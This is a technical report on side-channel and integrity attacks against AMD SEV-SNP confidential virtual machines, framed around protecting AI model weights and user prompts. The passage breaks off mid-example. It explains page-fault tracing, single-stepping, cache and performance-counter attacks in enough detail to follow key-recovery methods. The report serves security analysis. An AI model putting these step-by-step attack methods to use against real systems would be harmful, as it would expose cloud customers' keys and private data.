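# Side-channel and integrity attacks on AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines, and what they mean for AI workloads

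## What SEV-SNP protects and from whom

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a security feature of AMD's EPYC server processors. It keeps a virtual machine's memory and registers private from the company that runs the server, prevents that company's software from changing them undetected, and lets the virtual machine's owner check remotely what software it started with. AMD described the design in a 2020 white paper, *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More*, and the feature reached customers in 2021 with the third generation of EPYC chips, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. Researchers have since found many attacks that bypass these protections. AMD has fixed some of them but never promised to stop others.

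### What an ordinary host can see

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The software inside it, usually a complete operating system and its programs, runs as if it had a machine to itself, but it shares a physical server with other customers' virtual machines. A program on the server called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines, decides when each one runs and allocates their memory. The software inside a virtual machine is called the guest. The host is everything on the server that the cloud operator controls, including the hypervisor and the firmware that boots the server.

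On an ordinary server, the host can see everything its guests do. A guest's memory is a region of the server's own memory chips, where the data are stored unencrypted, and the hypervisor can read any of it. The hypervisor can also read a guest's registers, the small slots in which a processor holds the values it is working on. When something interrupts the guest, such as a timer or a request to a disk, the hardware writes the guest's registers into a save area in memory and returns control to the hypervisor, which can inspect or edit that save area before it lets the guest continue. The hypervisor can also freeze the guest and copy its whole state to a file. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the restraints on cloud providers are administrative, namely background checks, access audits and divided networks. These restraints don't change what a rogue administrator,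 or an intruder with an administrator's privileges, is technically able to do.

Encrypting the disk and the network connection doesn't protect data during computation, because the processor needs the data in plain form. Cryptographic methods exist for computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, but Wilke (2025) notes in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that their overhead has kept them out of general use. A confidential VM is the hardware alternative, a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor protects from the host.

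A confidential VM could let an AI developer run a model in somebody else's data center without giving the operator access to the model's weights or its users' data. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Inference is the computation that runs a user's prompt, which is text or other input, through the weights to produce an output. During inference, the weights, prompt and output are all in memory in usable form, so the operator of an ordinary server can copy them. The weights may have been very expensive to train, and anyone who has the file can run them. Prompts can include private information such as medical histories and unreleased source code. A company can also use confidential VMs to give its users evidence that its own staff cannot read their prompts.

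### Encrypted memory, readable caches

Memory encryption is the oldest layer. AMD introduced it for virtual machines in 2016 under the name SEV. Each guest gets its own key from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The Secure Processor loads the key into the memory controller, which handles all traffic to the memory modules. The hypervisor never receives the key. Every memory access by a guest carries that guest's identifying number, which the controller uses to select the key. The controller encrypts data written to the modules and decrypts data read from them. Third-generation EPYC chips use AES with a 128-bit key, and later generations support 256-bit keys.

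A hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets ciphertext. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data produce different ciphertext at different addresses. Writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext, so the host can detect repeated values and may infer secrets from them. Some newer chips can hide the ciphertext from the host.

The guest has to share some of its memory because it must exchange data with network cards and disks, which do not hold its key. It uses one bit in its own page tables to mark each page, a 4,096-byte block of memory, as private or shared. The host can read and write shared pages freely, so AMD advises protecting the data that passes through them with ordinary software encryption, such as HTTPS for network traffic and full disk encryption for storage.

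Data is unencrypted inside the processor, where the cores keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Wilke puts a read from the fastest cache at 3 to 5 clock cycles and a read from the memory modules at roughly 200 to 500. Much of that advantage would disappear if the chip had to decrypt data on every cache access, so AMD keeps data encrypted only outside the chip package. Inside the package, the processor labels cache entries with the guest's number so that requests from the hypervisor or another guest do not match them, which is access control rather than cryptography. Guests and the host still share some caches, and the time an access takes depends on what those caches currently hold. Indirect signals like this, from which an observer can infer protected data, are called side channels, and encrypting the memory modules does not remove them.

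### Encrypted registers

The original SEV did not encrypt the save area, so the hypervisor could read and change a guest's registers each time the guest stopped running. AMD fixed this in 2017 with SEV-ES (Encrypted State), which has the hardware encrypt the save area with the guest's key.

Before SEV-ES, hypervisors read a guest's registers to find out what it was requesting, such as access to a particular device. SEV-ES blocks this, so the processor instead raises an exception inside the guest. A handler in the guest's operating system works out which values the hypervisor needs, copies only those into a shared page, and then transfers control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor returns its answer through the same page. A malicious hypervisor can put anything there, so the guest has to check the answer before using it, but it has no good way to check some answers, such as input from a device.

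### The table that records who owns each page

Neither encryption scheme stops the host from moving memory around. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and in a virtual machine the hardware translates these in two steps. The guest's page tables turn a virtual address into a guest physical address, which appears to the guest to be a location in the memory chips. The nested page tables then turn the guest physical address into the real location. The hypervisor controls the nested tables because it has to divide the server's memory among its guests, so it can change at any moment which real page a guest physical address maps to.

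AMD lists four resulting attacks, none of which requires the key. In a replay attack, the host saves a page's ciphertext and restores it later, which could, for example, return a list of revoked passwords to last week's version. In a corruption attack, the host overwrites a page with junk. It cannot choose what the junk will decrypt to, but it can destroy data the guest needs. In aliasing, two guest addresses map to the same physical page, so a write to one also changes the other. In remapping, the host changes which physical page a guest address maps to. SEV and SEV-ES had no defense against any of these attacks, and Asad and colleagues cite published attacks, including SEVered, that exploited this weakness.

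SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for every page of physical memory that guests may use. A server with a terabyte of memory needs a table of about 4 gigabytes. Each entry records which guest owns the page, the guest physical address where it must appear, whether the guest has accepted it, and a few permissions. After the hardware translates an address, it checks the entry for the resulting physical page. If the owner, address or acceptance flag is wrong, the access fails. The processor caches the result with the translation, so it doesn't have to consult the table on every read.

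The check applies whenever a guest reads or writes its private memory, and whenever the host writes to any memory. AMD left host reads unchecked because it reasoned that encryption already protected the content.

No software can write to the table directly. The hypervisor uses the RMPUPDATE instruction to assign a page to a guest or take it back, and RMPUPDATE always clears the acceptance flag. The guest uses the PVALIDATE instruction to set the flag on its own pages, and the hypervisor cannot run PVALIDATE on the guest's behalf.

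Now suppose a guest has stored an encryption key at guest address A, and the real page behind A is X. The table entry for X names this guest and address A, with the flag set. The host would like the guest to find something else at A, so it edits the nested page tables to make A lead to another real page, Y. What happens when the guest next reads A depends on the entry for Y:

- If Y belongs to the host or to another guest, the owner does not match and the access fails.
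- If Y belongs to the same guest but at some other address B, the owner matches, the address does not, and the access fails.
- The host's best attempt is to run RMPUPDATE first and assign Y to this guest at address A. Owner and address now both match. But RMPUPDATE has cleared the acceptance flag, so the read raises an exception inside the guest.

The guest has already accepted the page at A, so a new request to accept it means that somebody has changed the physical page behind that address. The safe response is for the guest to shut down. The host also can't write old ciphertext directly into X, because X belongs to the guest and the hardware blocks the write.

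This protection depends partly on the guest's operating system. If the kernel responds to the exception by accepting the page, the host has two physical pages, X and Y, both accepted at address A, and can switch between them at will. AMD requires that a guest never accept the same address twice. The simplest way to comply is to accept all memory at boot and refuse any more afterwards.

The result, according to AMD, is that a guest that reads a private page must either see the value it last wrote there or get an exception. This strong guarantee depends almost entirely on the RMP. Wilke stresses that the memory encryption cannot detect altered or outdated ciphertext, apart from a check value on the saved registers. If the contents of a memory module change without going through the RMP check, the controller decrypts the changed data without signaling an error.

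| Feature | Announced | What it added | What a hostile host could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | 2016 | A separate memory encryption key for each guest | Read and edit saved registers; replay, corrupt, alias or remap memory |
| SEV-ES | 2017 | Encryption of the registers whenever a guest stops running | Replay, corrupt, alias or remap memory |
| SEV-SNP | 2020 | The RMP and page acceptance; attestation at any time during a guest's life | Watch the guest through side channels; refuse to run it |

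### Attestation

Attestation lets a customer check that the provider has switched these protections on. While a guest starts, the Secure Processor computes a cryptographic hash over the guest's initial memory pages, covering their contents, types and addresses. The running guest can then request an attestation report, which contains this hash, the launch policy (settings fixed at the start, such as whether the host may debug the guest), details of the platform, and a block of data that the guest chooses, often the hash of a public key. The Secure Processor signs the report with the VCEK, a key specific to that chip and to the firmware versions it runs. The customer, or a service the customer trusts, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the hash with the value expected for the right software. The customer sends the guest secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk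 or to a file of model weights, only after these checks pass. A valid report identifies the software but doesn't establish its quality, and the Secure Processor will also sign a report for an image that contains a backdoor.

### Intel's alternative

Intel's competing feature, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), relies on a software module, while AMD relies chiefly on the RMP. Intel writes and digitally signs the module, which runs in its own processor mode between the hypervisor and the guests. The hypervisor still decides which guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it must go through the module to carry out those decisions. The module maintains the nested page tables for private memory, saves a guest's registers when the guest stops, and wipes them before the hypervisor regains control. A host that reads a guest's private memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, which Intel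 says is meant to prevent ciphertext analysis. An optional 28-bit check value on each 64-byte block of memory catches simple physical tampering, but Intel claims no protection against denial of service or the physical replay of old memory contents. The drawback of this design is that every guest must trust a large program. When Google and Intel reviewed version 1.5 of the module, it had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report one flaw that let a hypervisor fully compromise a guest and four that leaked the module's own memory. Intel has since fixed all five.

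### The threat model as AMD wrote it

In the 2020 white paper, AMD asks customers to trust the chip's hardware, the Secure Processor and the guest itself. It treats all other software on the processor and every PCI device as fully untrusted, by which it means that they may be malicious and may conspire with one another. The untrusted software includes the hypervisor, the BIOS (the boot firmware), device drivers and other virtual machines.

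Before SEV-SNP, AMD assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might contain bugs but was not trying to attack its guests. AMD still applies this assumption to the older SEV and SEV-ES features. When researchers showed that they could extract secrets from both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP guests by measuring power use, AMD replied that a fully malicious hypervisor is outside the SEV-ES threat model.

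AMD explicitly does not guarantee that a guest will run under SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can withhold resources from the guest or terminate it at any time. AMD regards this as a feature, since a guest that the hypervisor could not stop would be a danger to the server.

SEV-SNP's threat model also excludes most side channels. AMD provides no specific hardware defense against attacks that observe a guest through the processor's caches, and leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code so that its memory accesses don't reveal secrets. It also excludes fingerprinting, in which the host works out what code a guest is running from its access patterns or from performance counters. In the white paper, AMD justifies this by saying that the sensitive part is typically the data in a database, not which version of the database software is running. That is reasonable for a database, but less reassuring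 for a program whose sequence of steps depends on the data it is processing, because the host can learn about the data from the pattern of execution.

There are partial exceptions. SEV-SNP has always offered optional protection against a hypervisor that manipulates the processor's branch prediction, and optional limits on the interrupts a hypervisor may send. AMD's Zen 5 processors add ciphertext hiding and a way to shield a guest's performance counters. But AMD's basic position has not changed. *SNPeek* (2026), which presents a toolkit for recording side-channel signals on production SEV-SNP machines, reports that AMD classed every technique in the toolkit as known, documented and out of scope.

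SEV-SNP's threat model covers only some physical attacks. AMD includes cold boot attacks, in which a thief removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on the memory bus while the guest is running because it considers them very complex and says they require considerable local access and equipment. In October 2025, after researchers carried out such an attack on server-grade DDR5 memory, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation and pointed to the threat table in its white paper. AMD gave another group the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

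AMD sometimes fixes vulnerabilities that fall outside its threat model. One group reported that an attacker with physical access could run their own code on the Secure Processor. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD also placed this attack outside the threat model, but it released firmware fixes in December 2025. AMD lists mitigations against physical and side-channel attacks among the new capabilities of its EPYC 9006 generation.

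SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks, but the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building that houses the hardware. As Asad and colleagues point out, the threat model treats that company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but trusted when it keeps the hardware. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the attacker is a single remote administrator, but much less so if the attacker is the provider as a whole. How far customers should accept the exclusion is disputed.

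### Three attackers

Attacks on SEV-SNP differ widely in what they require of the attacker, so this report names three attacker positions.

The hypervisor attacker controls the host's software from the moment the hypervisor starts. This could be an administrator with full privileges or an outsider who broke out of another customer's virtual machine. The attacker can schedule and interrupt the guest, edit the nested page tables, and read any ciphertext the chip does not hide and any performance counters it leaves accessible. AMD designed SEV-SNP to defend against this attacker, though by AMD's definition much of what the attacker can learn through side channels is not a breach.

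The firmware attacker also controls the boot firmware, and so can influence how the server configures itself before the hypervisor starts. A cloud operator has this control by default, whereas an intruder must first install modified firmware. AMD lists the BIOS among the untrusted components, so a successful attack from this position also violates SEV-SNP's security guarantees. The amount of control an attack requires matters when assessing a new one. Skyfall and Mior, two attacks made public in November 2026, let a malicious host read data inside SEV-SNP guests. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior, which can also modify a guest's memory and fake its attestation report, requires more than that.

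A physical attacker can touch the hardware. This might be a technician, the operator, or someone who handles memory modules before they reach the data center. Wilke describes an attack on SEV-SNP that needs only a short time with the memory modules. Other attacks need an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, to stay in place while the guest runs. A physical attacker usually controls software too. For example, the memory aliasing attack that AMD declined to mitigate requires both privileged access and access to the motherboard.

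## Tracing a guest through page faults, caches, counters and power

A malicious hypervisor cannot read a guest's private memory, but it controls when the guest runs and maintains the nested page tables that every memory access depends on. It can therefore record which parts of memory the guest touches and in what order. If that order depends on a secret, the record can reveal the secret. The attacks below do not break the encryption or the RMP.

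### Page-fault tracing

Each entry in the nested page tables has a "present" bit. If the bit is clear when the guest tries to use that page, the processor stops the guest and reports a page fault to the hypervisor. Ordinary hypervisors rely on this to hand out memory only when a guest first needs it. A hostile one can use the same mechanism to follow the guest around:

1. The hypervisor clears the present bit on all of the guest's pages and lets the guest run.
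2. The guest's next memory access causes a fault. The hypervisor receives the guest physical address of the page and learns whether the guest was reading data, writing data or fetching an instruction.
3. The hypervisor logs the page and sets its present bit again.
4. It clears the bit on the page the guest was using before, so that a return to that page will also fault, and resumes the guest. The guest repeats the access, which now succeeds, and carries on until it needs another page.

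The RMP does not interfere, because the hypervisor restores the same physical page at the same guest address with its acceptance flag still set. The guest receives no exception, since these faults go to the hypervisor. The log contains no noise because it depends only on what the guest does. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2026) measured about 19,000 clock cycles per fault, or roughly 159,000 logged faults a second on a 3 GHz processor.

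Suppose a guest processes a secret key one bit at a time. The main loop is on page L. For every bit, the loop calls a squaring routine on page S, and if the bit is 1 it also calls a multiplication routine on page M. Many implementations of RSA, a common signature scheme, have roughly this shape. With the key 101, the guest fetches code from these pages:

| Key bit | Code pages, in order |
|---|---|
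| 1 | L, S, L, M |
| 0 | L, S |
| 1 | L, S, L, M |

The host logs L, S, L, M, L, S, L, S, L, M. Each S starts a new bit, and the bit is 1 if an M follows before the next S. The host recovers the key from this log without reading the key directly.

The attack fails if the compiler puts all three routines on one page, because the host cannot see where in the page's 4,096 bytes an access falls. Attackers then need one of the finer signals described below. Page faults are still useful for finding the right moment to start measuring. The Linux kernel loads at a different address on each boot, but its code stays in the same order, so a sequence of page offsets can identify a kernel function after any reboot. In *SEV-Step*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2023) recognized disk decryption from a sequence of seven code-page accesses.

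### Single-stepping

SEV-Step is a software framework that lets a malicious hypervisor stop an SEV-SNP guest after every instruction. It uses the processor's timer, which hypervisors already use to interrupt guests regularly. The attacker sets the timer to a very short delay and enters the guest. A processor acts on an interrupt only between instructions, so if the timer expires during the guest's first instruction, the processor finishes that instruction and then returns control to the hypervisor. If the timer expires too early, the guest executes nothing (a zero-step) and the attacker tries again. If it expires too late, the guest executes several instructions unobserved (a multi-step).

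The timer has only a narrow window in which to interrupt the guest after exactly one instruction. Wilke and colleagues widened it by discarding the guest's cached address translations before each entry. The processor then has to look up the first instruction's address in the page tables, which takes long enough for the timer to interrupt reliably. They tested this on an EPYC 7763, a third-generation chip, with 4,000 instructions that do nothing. With the timer alone, they got 32 multi-steps that skipped an average of 37 instructions each. When they also discarded the translations, they stepped through all 4,000 instructions one at a time, with 1,158 zero-steps that only slowed the run.

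A hostile host can make all the remaining adjustments. The researchers reserved a core for the guest, fixed the clock frequency and switched off the hardware that loads data into the caches before it is needed. They also withheld the timer interrupts that the guest's operating system expects, because otherwise they would have been stepping through its interrupt handler.

The duration of a step can reveal what kind of instruction the guest ran. Wilke and colleagues measured each instruction 100,000 times and could distinguish slow instructions, such as the one that generates random numbers, from fast ones such as addition. An attacker needs many repetitions to tell additions from multiplications, which take similar times, or to learn anything about the numbers in a division.

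Single-stepping is very slow. One of Zhang and colleagues' test programs normally finished in 0.46 milliseconds, but took 0.56 seconds under page-fault tracing (about 1,200 times as long) and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping added (almost 19,000 times as long). Attackers therefore usually trace page faults until the guest reaches the function of interest, then start single-stepping.

### Cache timing

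Cache attacks can locate an access to within 64 bytes, the size of a cache line. A cache is divided into sets, each with room for a few lines, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it can occupy. In a Prime+Probe attack, the host fills a set with its own data, lets the guest run briefly, and then times reading that data again. A slow read means that something pushed the host's data out, most likely the guest accessing memory that maps to the same set.

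SEV-SNP's labels on cache entries prevent the host from getting a cache hit on the guest's data, which rules out Flush+Reload, a popular alternative to Prime+Probe. The labels don't stop Prime+Probe, because the host reads only its own data, which competes with the guest's for cache space.

Wilke and colleagues used Prime+Probe with single-stepping to steal the key to a guest's encrypted disk. Modern processors have AES instructions that use no tables in memory, but Linux also includes older software versions of AES that look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. The disk's header specifies which implementation to use and was not authenticated, so the host could edit it to select a table-based one. The host also hid the AES instructions from the guest. SEV-SNP allows this, so a customer has to check for it during attestation.

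Each lookup table holds 256 entries across 16 cache lines, so seeing which line the guest accesses narrows a lookup to 16 possible entries. The observations were noisy because processors start later instructions before earlier ones have finished, and the later instructions' memory accesses leave traces in the cache even when the host interrupts the guest before those instructions complete. Wilke and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick out the real access. It was right about 90% of the time for the encryption tables and a little under 70% of the time for most of the decryption tables.

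The researchers needed only one mounting of the disk, during which they recorded 70 block decryptions, 34 with known contents. A 96-core machine then took about 13 hours to find the key. The developers of the disk encryption software responded by disallowing the selection of specific cipher implementations. That does not help with ciphers such as Blowfish, because every implementation in the kernel was vulnerable.

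Zhang and colleagues later made the measurement much cleaner by widening the timing gap between hits and misses in the second-level cache, which the host shares with a guest on the same core. A miss there normally takes only about 40 cycles longer than a hit because the third-level cache supplies the data. AMD chips since Zen 3, the design in the EPYC 7003 series, have controls that reserve space in the third-level cache, and the researchers used them to keep their own data out of it. When the guest displaced their data from the second-level cache, it had to be fetched from memory, and the gap grew to more than 700 cycles. They could monitor all 64 lines of a page together, which took about 249,000 cycles per page fault.

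### Quality-of-service controls

Cloud operators use quality-of-service features to stop one customer's virtual machine from crowding out the others. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) acknowledges a report that a malicious hypervisor can exploit five of these features against SEV-SNP guests. Two measure how much cache and memory bandwidth a virtual machine uses. The other three let the host divide up the cache, set separate cache limits for code and data, and cap memory bandwidth.

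AMD's notice omits the secrets recovered, the processors tested and the number of observations, so these channels are hard to compare with the others. Zhang and colleagues did measure how much cache controls can help an attacker, though on an older Intel Xeon. When they confined a program to 8 of the 20 slots in each cache set, the number of addresses an attacker had to load to fill a set dropped from 22 to 10.

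Another shared component is the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need next. According to AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*, an attack called GhostFetch uses leftover prefetcher state to test whether a guest loaded from an expected address or followed an expected pattern of accesses. Each test takes multiple runs.

### Performance counters

Processors can count events such as cache misses, completed instructions and divisions. Programmers use the counts to find bottlenecks, and cloud operators use them to diagnose problems or detect attacks. Intel disables most of these counters while an enclave of its older SGX system is running. *CounterSEVeillance*, by Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, shows that counters stayed active while an SEV-SNP guest ran on an AMD EPYC 7313P, a Zen 3 chip. The researchers ran a benchmark inside the guest, monitored 335 types of event from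 the host, and saw activity on 228 of them.

Two of those counters are enough to follow a program's decisions. A branch is an instruction that can make the program jump elsewhere. One counter records completed branches and the other records branches that actually jumped. The host single-steps the guest and reads both after each step:

- If neither count rises, the instruction was not a branch.
- If only the first rises, the instruction was a conditional branch and the program did not jump.
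- If both rise, the program jumped.

With a copy of the program, the attacker can match this record to the code and work out what each condition must have been. In the earlier example, this would reveal the key even if all three routines shared a page.

Gast and colleagues did this to Mbed TLS, a widely used cryptographic library. Recording one RSA-4096 signature took about 200,000 steps and just over seven minutes. They repeated the attack with 10 keys and recovered each key completely from a single recording. Their tests used the simplest setting of the library's algorithm, which handles one key bit at a time, but they cite earlier work on extending such attacks to other settings.

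They also attacked the six-digit codes used as a second login factor. The library they tested compares the submitted code with the correct one digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch. The host can see where it stops, so an attacker can work out the code one digit at a time. This took 31.1 guesses on average, compared with 500,000 for blind guessing, and all 50 attempts succeeded before the code expired. A separate attack on the same library recovered the long-term secret that generates the codes. It worked in 74 of 86 attempts, each of which targeted a single verification and took less than a second.

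Counters can also expose differences too small to time. On Zen 3, certain divisions take seven or eight cycles depending on the size of the result, a difference that earlier researchers had failed to detect by timing. Gast and colleagues used a counter for busy division cycles and classified every division correctly in 398 of 400 runs. That is accurate enough to support a known attack on HQC, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

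### Power readings

A processor's power use varies slightly with the instructions it runs and the data they handle. AMD chips report energy use through an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which the hypervisor can read without special equipment. An earlier attack, PwrLeak, inferred instruction types from power reports, but Wilke and colleagues note that its experiments covered only the original version of SEV.

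PowerHooK, which AMD disclosed in August 2026, extends this approach to SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. RAPL readings are too coarse to reveal much about one execution of a short piece of code, so PowerHooK makes the processor execute the same guest code repeatedly through transient execution, work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. The repetition amplifies the signal and averages out the noise. The researchers extracted bytes of an AES key. AMD's notice lists affected chips from the EPYC 7001 through 9005 series but does not give the number of readings the attack needed.

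### Measuring leaks in whole applications

Most of these demonstrations target cryptographic keys, where success is easy to define. A leak is harder to define in a program that processes personal data, because the attacker may already have a good guess about the data. Zhang and colleagues built the SNPeek toolkit to measure leakage in such programs. It records page faults, cache accesses, performance counters and changes in ciphertext, then trains statistical models to infer the secret from these recordings.

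They score an attack by how much it improves on the best guess without side channels. A score of 0 means the recordings add nothing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. For example, if the secret is one of two equally likely values, guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

Their first case study was a private lookup service built with Google's Project Oak, in which the operator is not supposed to learn which database entry a user requests. The researchers filled a database with 1,000 entries and found that different lookups touched recognizably different pages and cache lines. They then tried two defenses, recording 1,500 traces for each of two sequences of lookups. One defense scans the whole database on every request. The other is Signal's implementation of oblivious RAM, which rearranges data so that the locations accessed do not reveal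 the item. A model given only page accesses scored just 0.03 against both defenses. When the researchers added changes in ciphertext, its scores rose to 0.80 for the scan and 0.32 for Signal's code. Signal designed its code for Intel's SGX, which doesn't expose ciphertext in this way, so the result is weak evidence about the security of Signal's own service.

The second study concerned a service that reports common items without revealing rare ones. Google has used SEV-SNP guests this way to discover new words that people type on their phones. The researchers first found leaks in Google's open-source code, then switched to a smaller program with the same basic algorithm so that they could trace the cause. An operator could submit 99 fake reports of one website to learn whether a real user reported the same site or another. If the user reported another site, the program's list gains an entry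 and the program runs a loop one extra time. After training on 1,500 traces of each case, even a simple model distinguished the two cases with a perfect score of 1.0.

Adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at the setting the researchers highlight, hid the number of loops. But an earlier stage of the program still revealed the answer through how often it used each page. In a harder test, the user's site came from a list of 1,000 popular sites, 301 of which had addresses that could hint at a country or language. From 5,000 traces, the researchers' models perfectly distinguished the 301 sites from the rest, and scored 0.44 on identifying which of the 301 it was.

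These results assume a strong attacker, an operator who can insert fake users and knows how popular each site is. Zhang and colleagues point out that an independent gateway between users and servers would make it harder to send a particular person's data to a machine the attacker is monitoring.

In the third case, the leak was deliberate. Some services let outside companies run their own code on private data inside the guest, in a sandbox that stops the code from logging or sending the data. A malicious function can still signal to the hypervisor through its memory accesses. The researchers built one that wrote to a different place in a buffer depending on each secret byte, while the host monitored which part of the ciphertext changed. They sent 48 bytes 100 times without an error, at an average of 497 kilobits per second. At that speed, a gigabyte would take about four and a half hours.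 Hiding the ciphertext would not fully close the channel, because a version that used only page faults also worked.

### Recovering WebAssembly code

A guest's secrets may include the program it runs. *Lost in the Pages* (Berthilsson and Gehrmann, 2025) studies WebAssembly, a format for programs that can run on many kinds of hardware. A customer might load a proprietary WebAssembly program into a guest over an encrypted connection and expect the host not to learn what the program does.

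They attacked an interpreter, a program that reads WebAssembly operations one by one and carries them out. This makes the attacker's job easier, because WebAssembly has only 172 core operations and the interpreter executes several processor instructions for each, such as eight for a simple addition. The interpreter looks up every operation in a table to find the code that handles it. Each lookup produces a distinctive pattern, a read followed by a jump, which the attacker can use to see where one operation ends and the next begins.

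The researchers first ran known programs on a similar setup and recorded a fingerprint for each operation: the pages it touched, the types of access and the time each step took. Then they single-stepped the victim on an EPYC 8124P, a Zen 4 chip, and looked for the closest matches. They correctly identified between 67% and 78% of the operations across seven test programs, including AES encryption and a chess engine. Each result came from one recording. Earlier work on the same interpreter in Intel's SGX had recovered 28%. Ignoring step times reduced the accuracy by only 8% to 15%, so most of the information came from memory accesses.

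The recovered program is incomplete, and the scoring treats some similar operations as identical, such as 32-bit and 64-bit additions. The attacker must also know which interpreter the guest uses, and the method assumes that nobody has modified it to disguise its behavior. A customer might notice the delay, since single-stepping stretched one run from 22.2 milliseconds to 38.666 seconds, a slowdown of about 1,700 times. (The paper gives the factor as 17,405, which does not match its timings.) Berthilsson and Gehrmann note that developers are starting to run language models inside WebAssembly, where this kind of attack could reveal a model's structure.

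### AMD's answers

AMD's *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024) confirmed that no version of SEV protected the performance counters and announced performance-counter virtualization, a hardware feature designed to stop a hypervisor from monitoring a guest's counts. The feature starts with Zen 5, the design in the EPYC 9005 series, so the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series have no hardware fix. For older chips, AMD recommends software changes, according to Vulners' *Control Flow Reconstruction using HPCs* (2026), a copy of an AMD notice about a related attack. Even on Zen 5, the hypervisor software has to support the feature, and Linux's KVM did not when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

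Hiding the counters would also make single-stepping less convenient, but would not prevent it. SEV-Step uses the counters to check how many instructions the guest executed. Without them, an attacker could still use a bit in the page tables to tell whether the guest made any progress, though not whether it executed one instruction or several.

AMD's answer to PowerHooK is a configuration option in SEV-SNP that restricts or disables the hypervisor's access to RAPL. AMD does not tie this option to a particular generation. It offers no hardware defense on any generation against attacks that use page faults, cache timing or the quality-of-service controls, only its usual advice to write code whose running time, branches and memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

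That advice is sound for cryptography. The disk-key attack depended on forcing the guest to use an outdated implementation, and scanning the whole database stopped the page-level leak from the lookup service. But the main attraction of a confidential VM is that customers can move existing software into it without rewriting it. Gast and colleagues argue that checking an entire guest for such leaks could take decades of work, and Wilke considers rewriting all of the software infeasible. The library that checked login codes was ordinary software, and its digit-by-digit comparison would be harmless on a machine with a trusted owner.

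### Intel's defense against single-stepping

Intel TDX has a built-in defense against single-stepping. If an interrupt arrives within about 4,000 cycles of the guest starting to run, the TDX module treats it as a possible attack and lets the guest execute a small random number of instructions before the hypervisor regains control. AMD has no comparable software layer for such a check.

Wilke and two colleagues found two flaws in this defense and published them in 2024 as TDXdown. The first let a hypervisor avoid triggering the protection and single-step the guest again. The second was in the protection itself, which still let the hypervisor work out how many instructions the guest had executed. These counts reveal less than single-stepping does, but they were enough to extract cryptographic keys from the wolfSSL and OpenSSL libraries.

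Intel then strengthened the defense in version 1.5.06 of the module, which stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues defeated it again in *TDXploit* (2025). They used a TDX guest they controlled to recover the defense's internal state, then predicted how many instructions it would let a victim execute. This let them single-step the victim with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than they could achieve with no defense, taking one step every 3.7 milliseconds. They also found a cache attack that works on any part of a TDX guest's memory, and recovered an AES key from a table-based implementation after observing 8,986 encryptions.

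Even a perfect version of Intel's defense would not stop the hypervisor from tracing page faults. The hypervisor can ask the TDX module to block a range of a guest's memory and then learn when the guest next tries to use it. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a tool that analyzes such leaks in real TDX workloads.

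## Leaks from repeated ciphertext

A hostile host can use page-fault tracing to learn where a guest reads and writes, but not what it stores there. On a server without ciphertext hiding, the host can also read the encrypted contents of a page before and after each write. It can't decrypt them without the key, but it can tell whether the guest has stored the same value in the same place as before, and that has been enough to extract cryptographic keys and passwords.

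### The encryption formula

The memory controller encrypts each 16-byte block of memory separately. To store a value v at physical address a, it computes the ciphertext

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a).

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. P is AES encryption with the guest's key. The mask m, which AMD calls a tweak, depends only on the address. According to AMD (2022), since the second generation of EPYC chips the function T has also included a random number chosen when the server boots. That number is fixed until the next boot and the key is fixed while the guest runs, so only v and a can vary.

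The ciphertext at an address therefore changes exactly when the value changes. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and because AES is reversible, P never turns two different inputs into the same output. If v₁ and v₂ produce equal ciphertexts at address a, then P(v₁ ⊕ m) = P(v₂ ⊕ m), so v₁ ⊕ m = v₂ ⊕ m and v₁ = v₂.

The mask hides repeats at different addresses. Without it, a page of zeros would encrypt to the same 16 bytes of ciphertext repeated 256 times. Newer chips use XTS, a standardized version of the scheme, but Asad and colleagues point out that it is just as deterministic.

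AMD's designers could have avoided the repeats by mixing something new, such as a counter, into every write. But the controller would then have to store a counter for every block to decrypt it later, and a terabyte of memory contains about 69 billion blocks. The first version of Intel's SGX stored such values, which was practical because it protected only a small amount of memory, according to *Obelix* (2025). *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) estimates that keeping fresh masks in memory would at least halve the memory controller's performance. With AMD's formula, the controller can decrypt any block using only the key and the block's address.

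### Two small examples

Suppose a guest holds two numbers, A = 5 and B = 9, and swaps them if a secret bit is 1. A careful programmer makes the guest execute the same instructions and write to both locations whatever the bit is. Page faults and cache timing then reveal nothing about the bit, but the ciphertext does:

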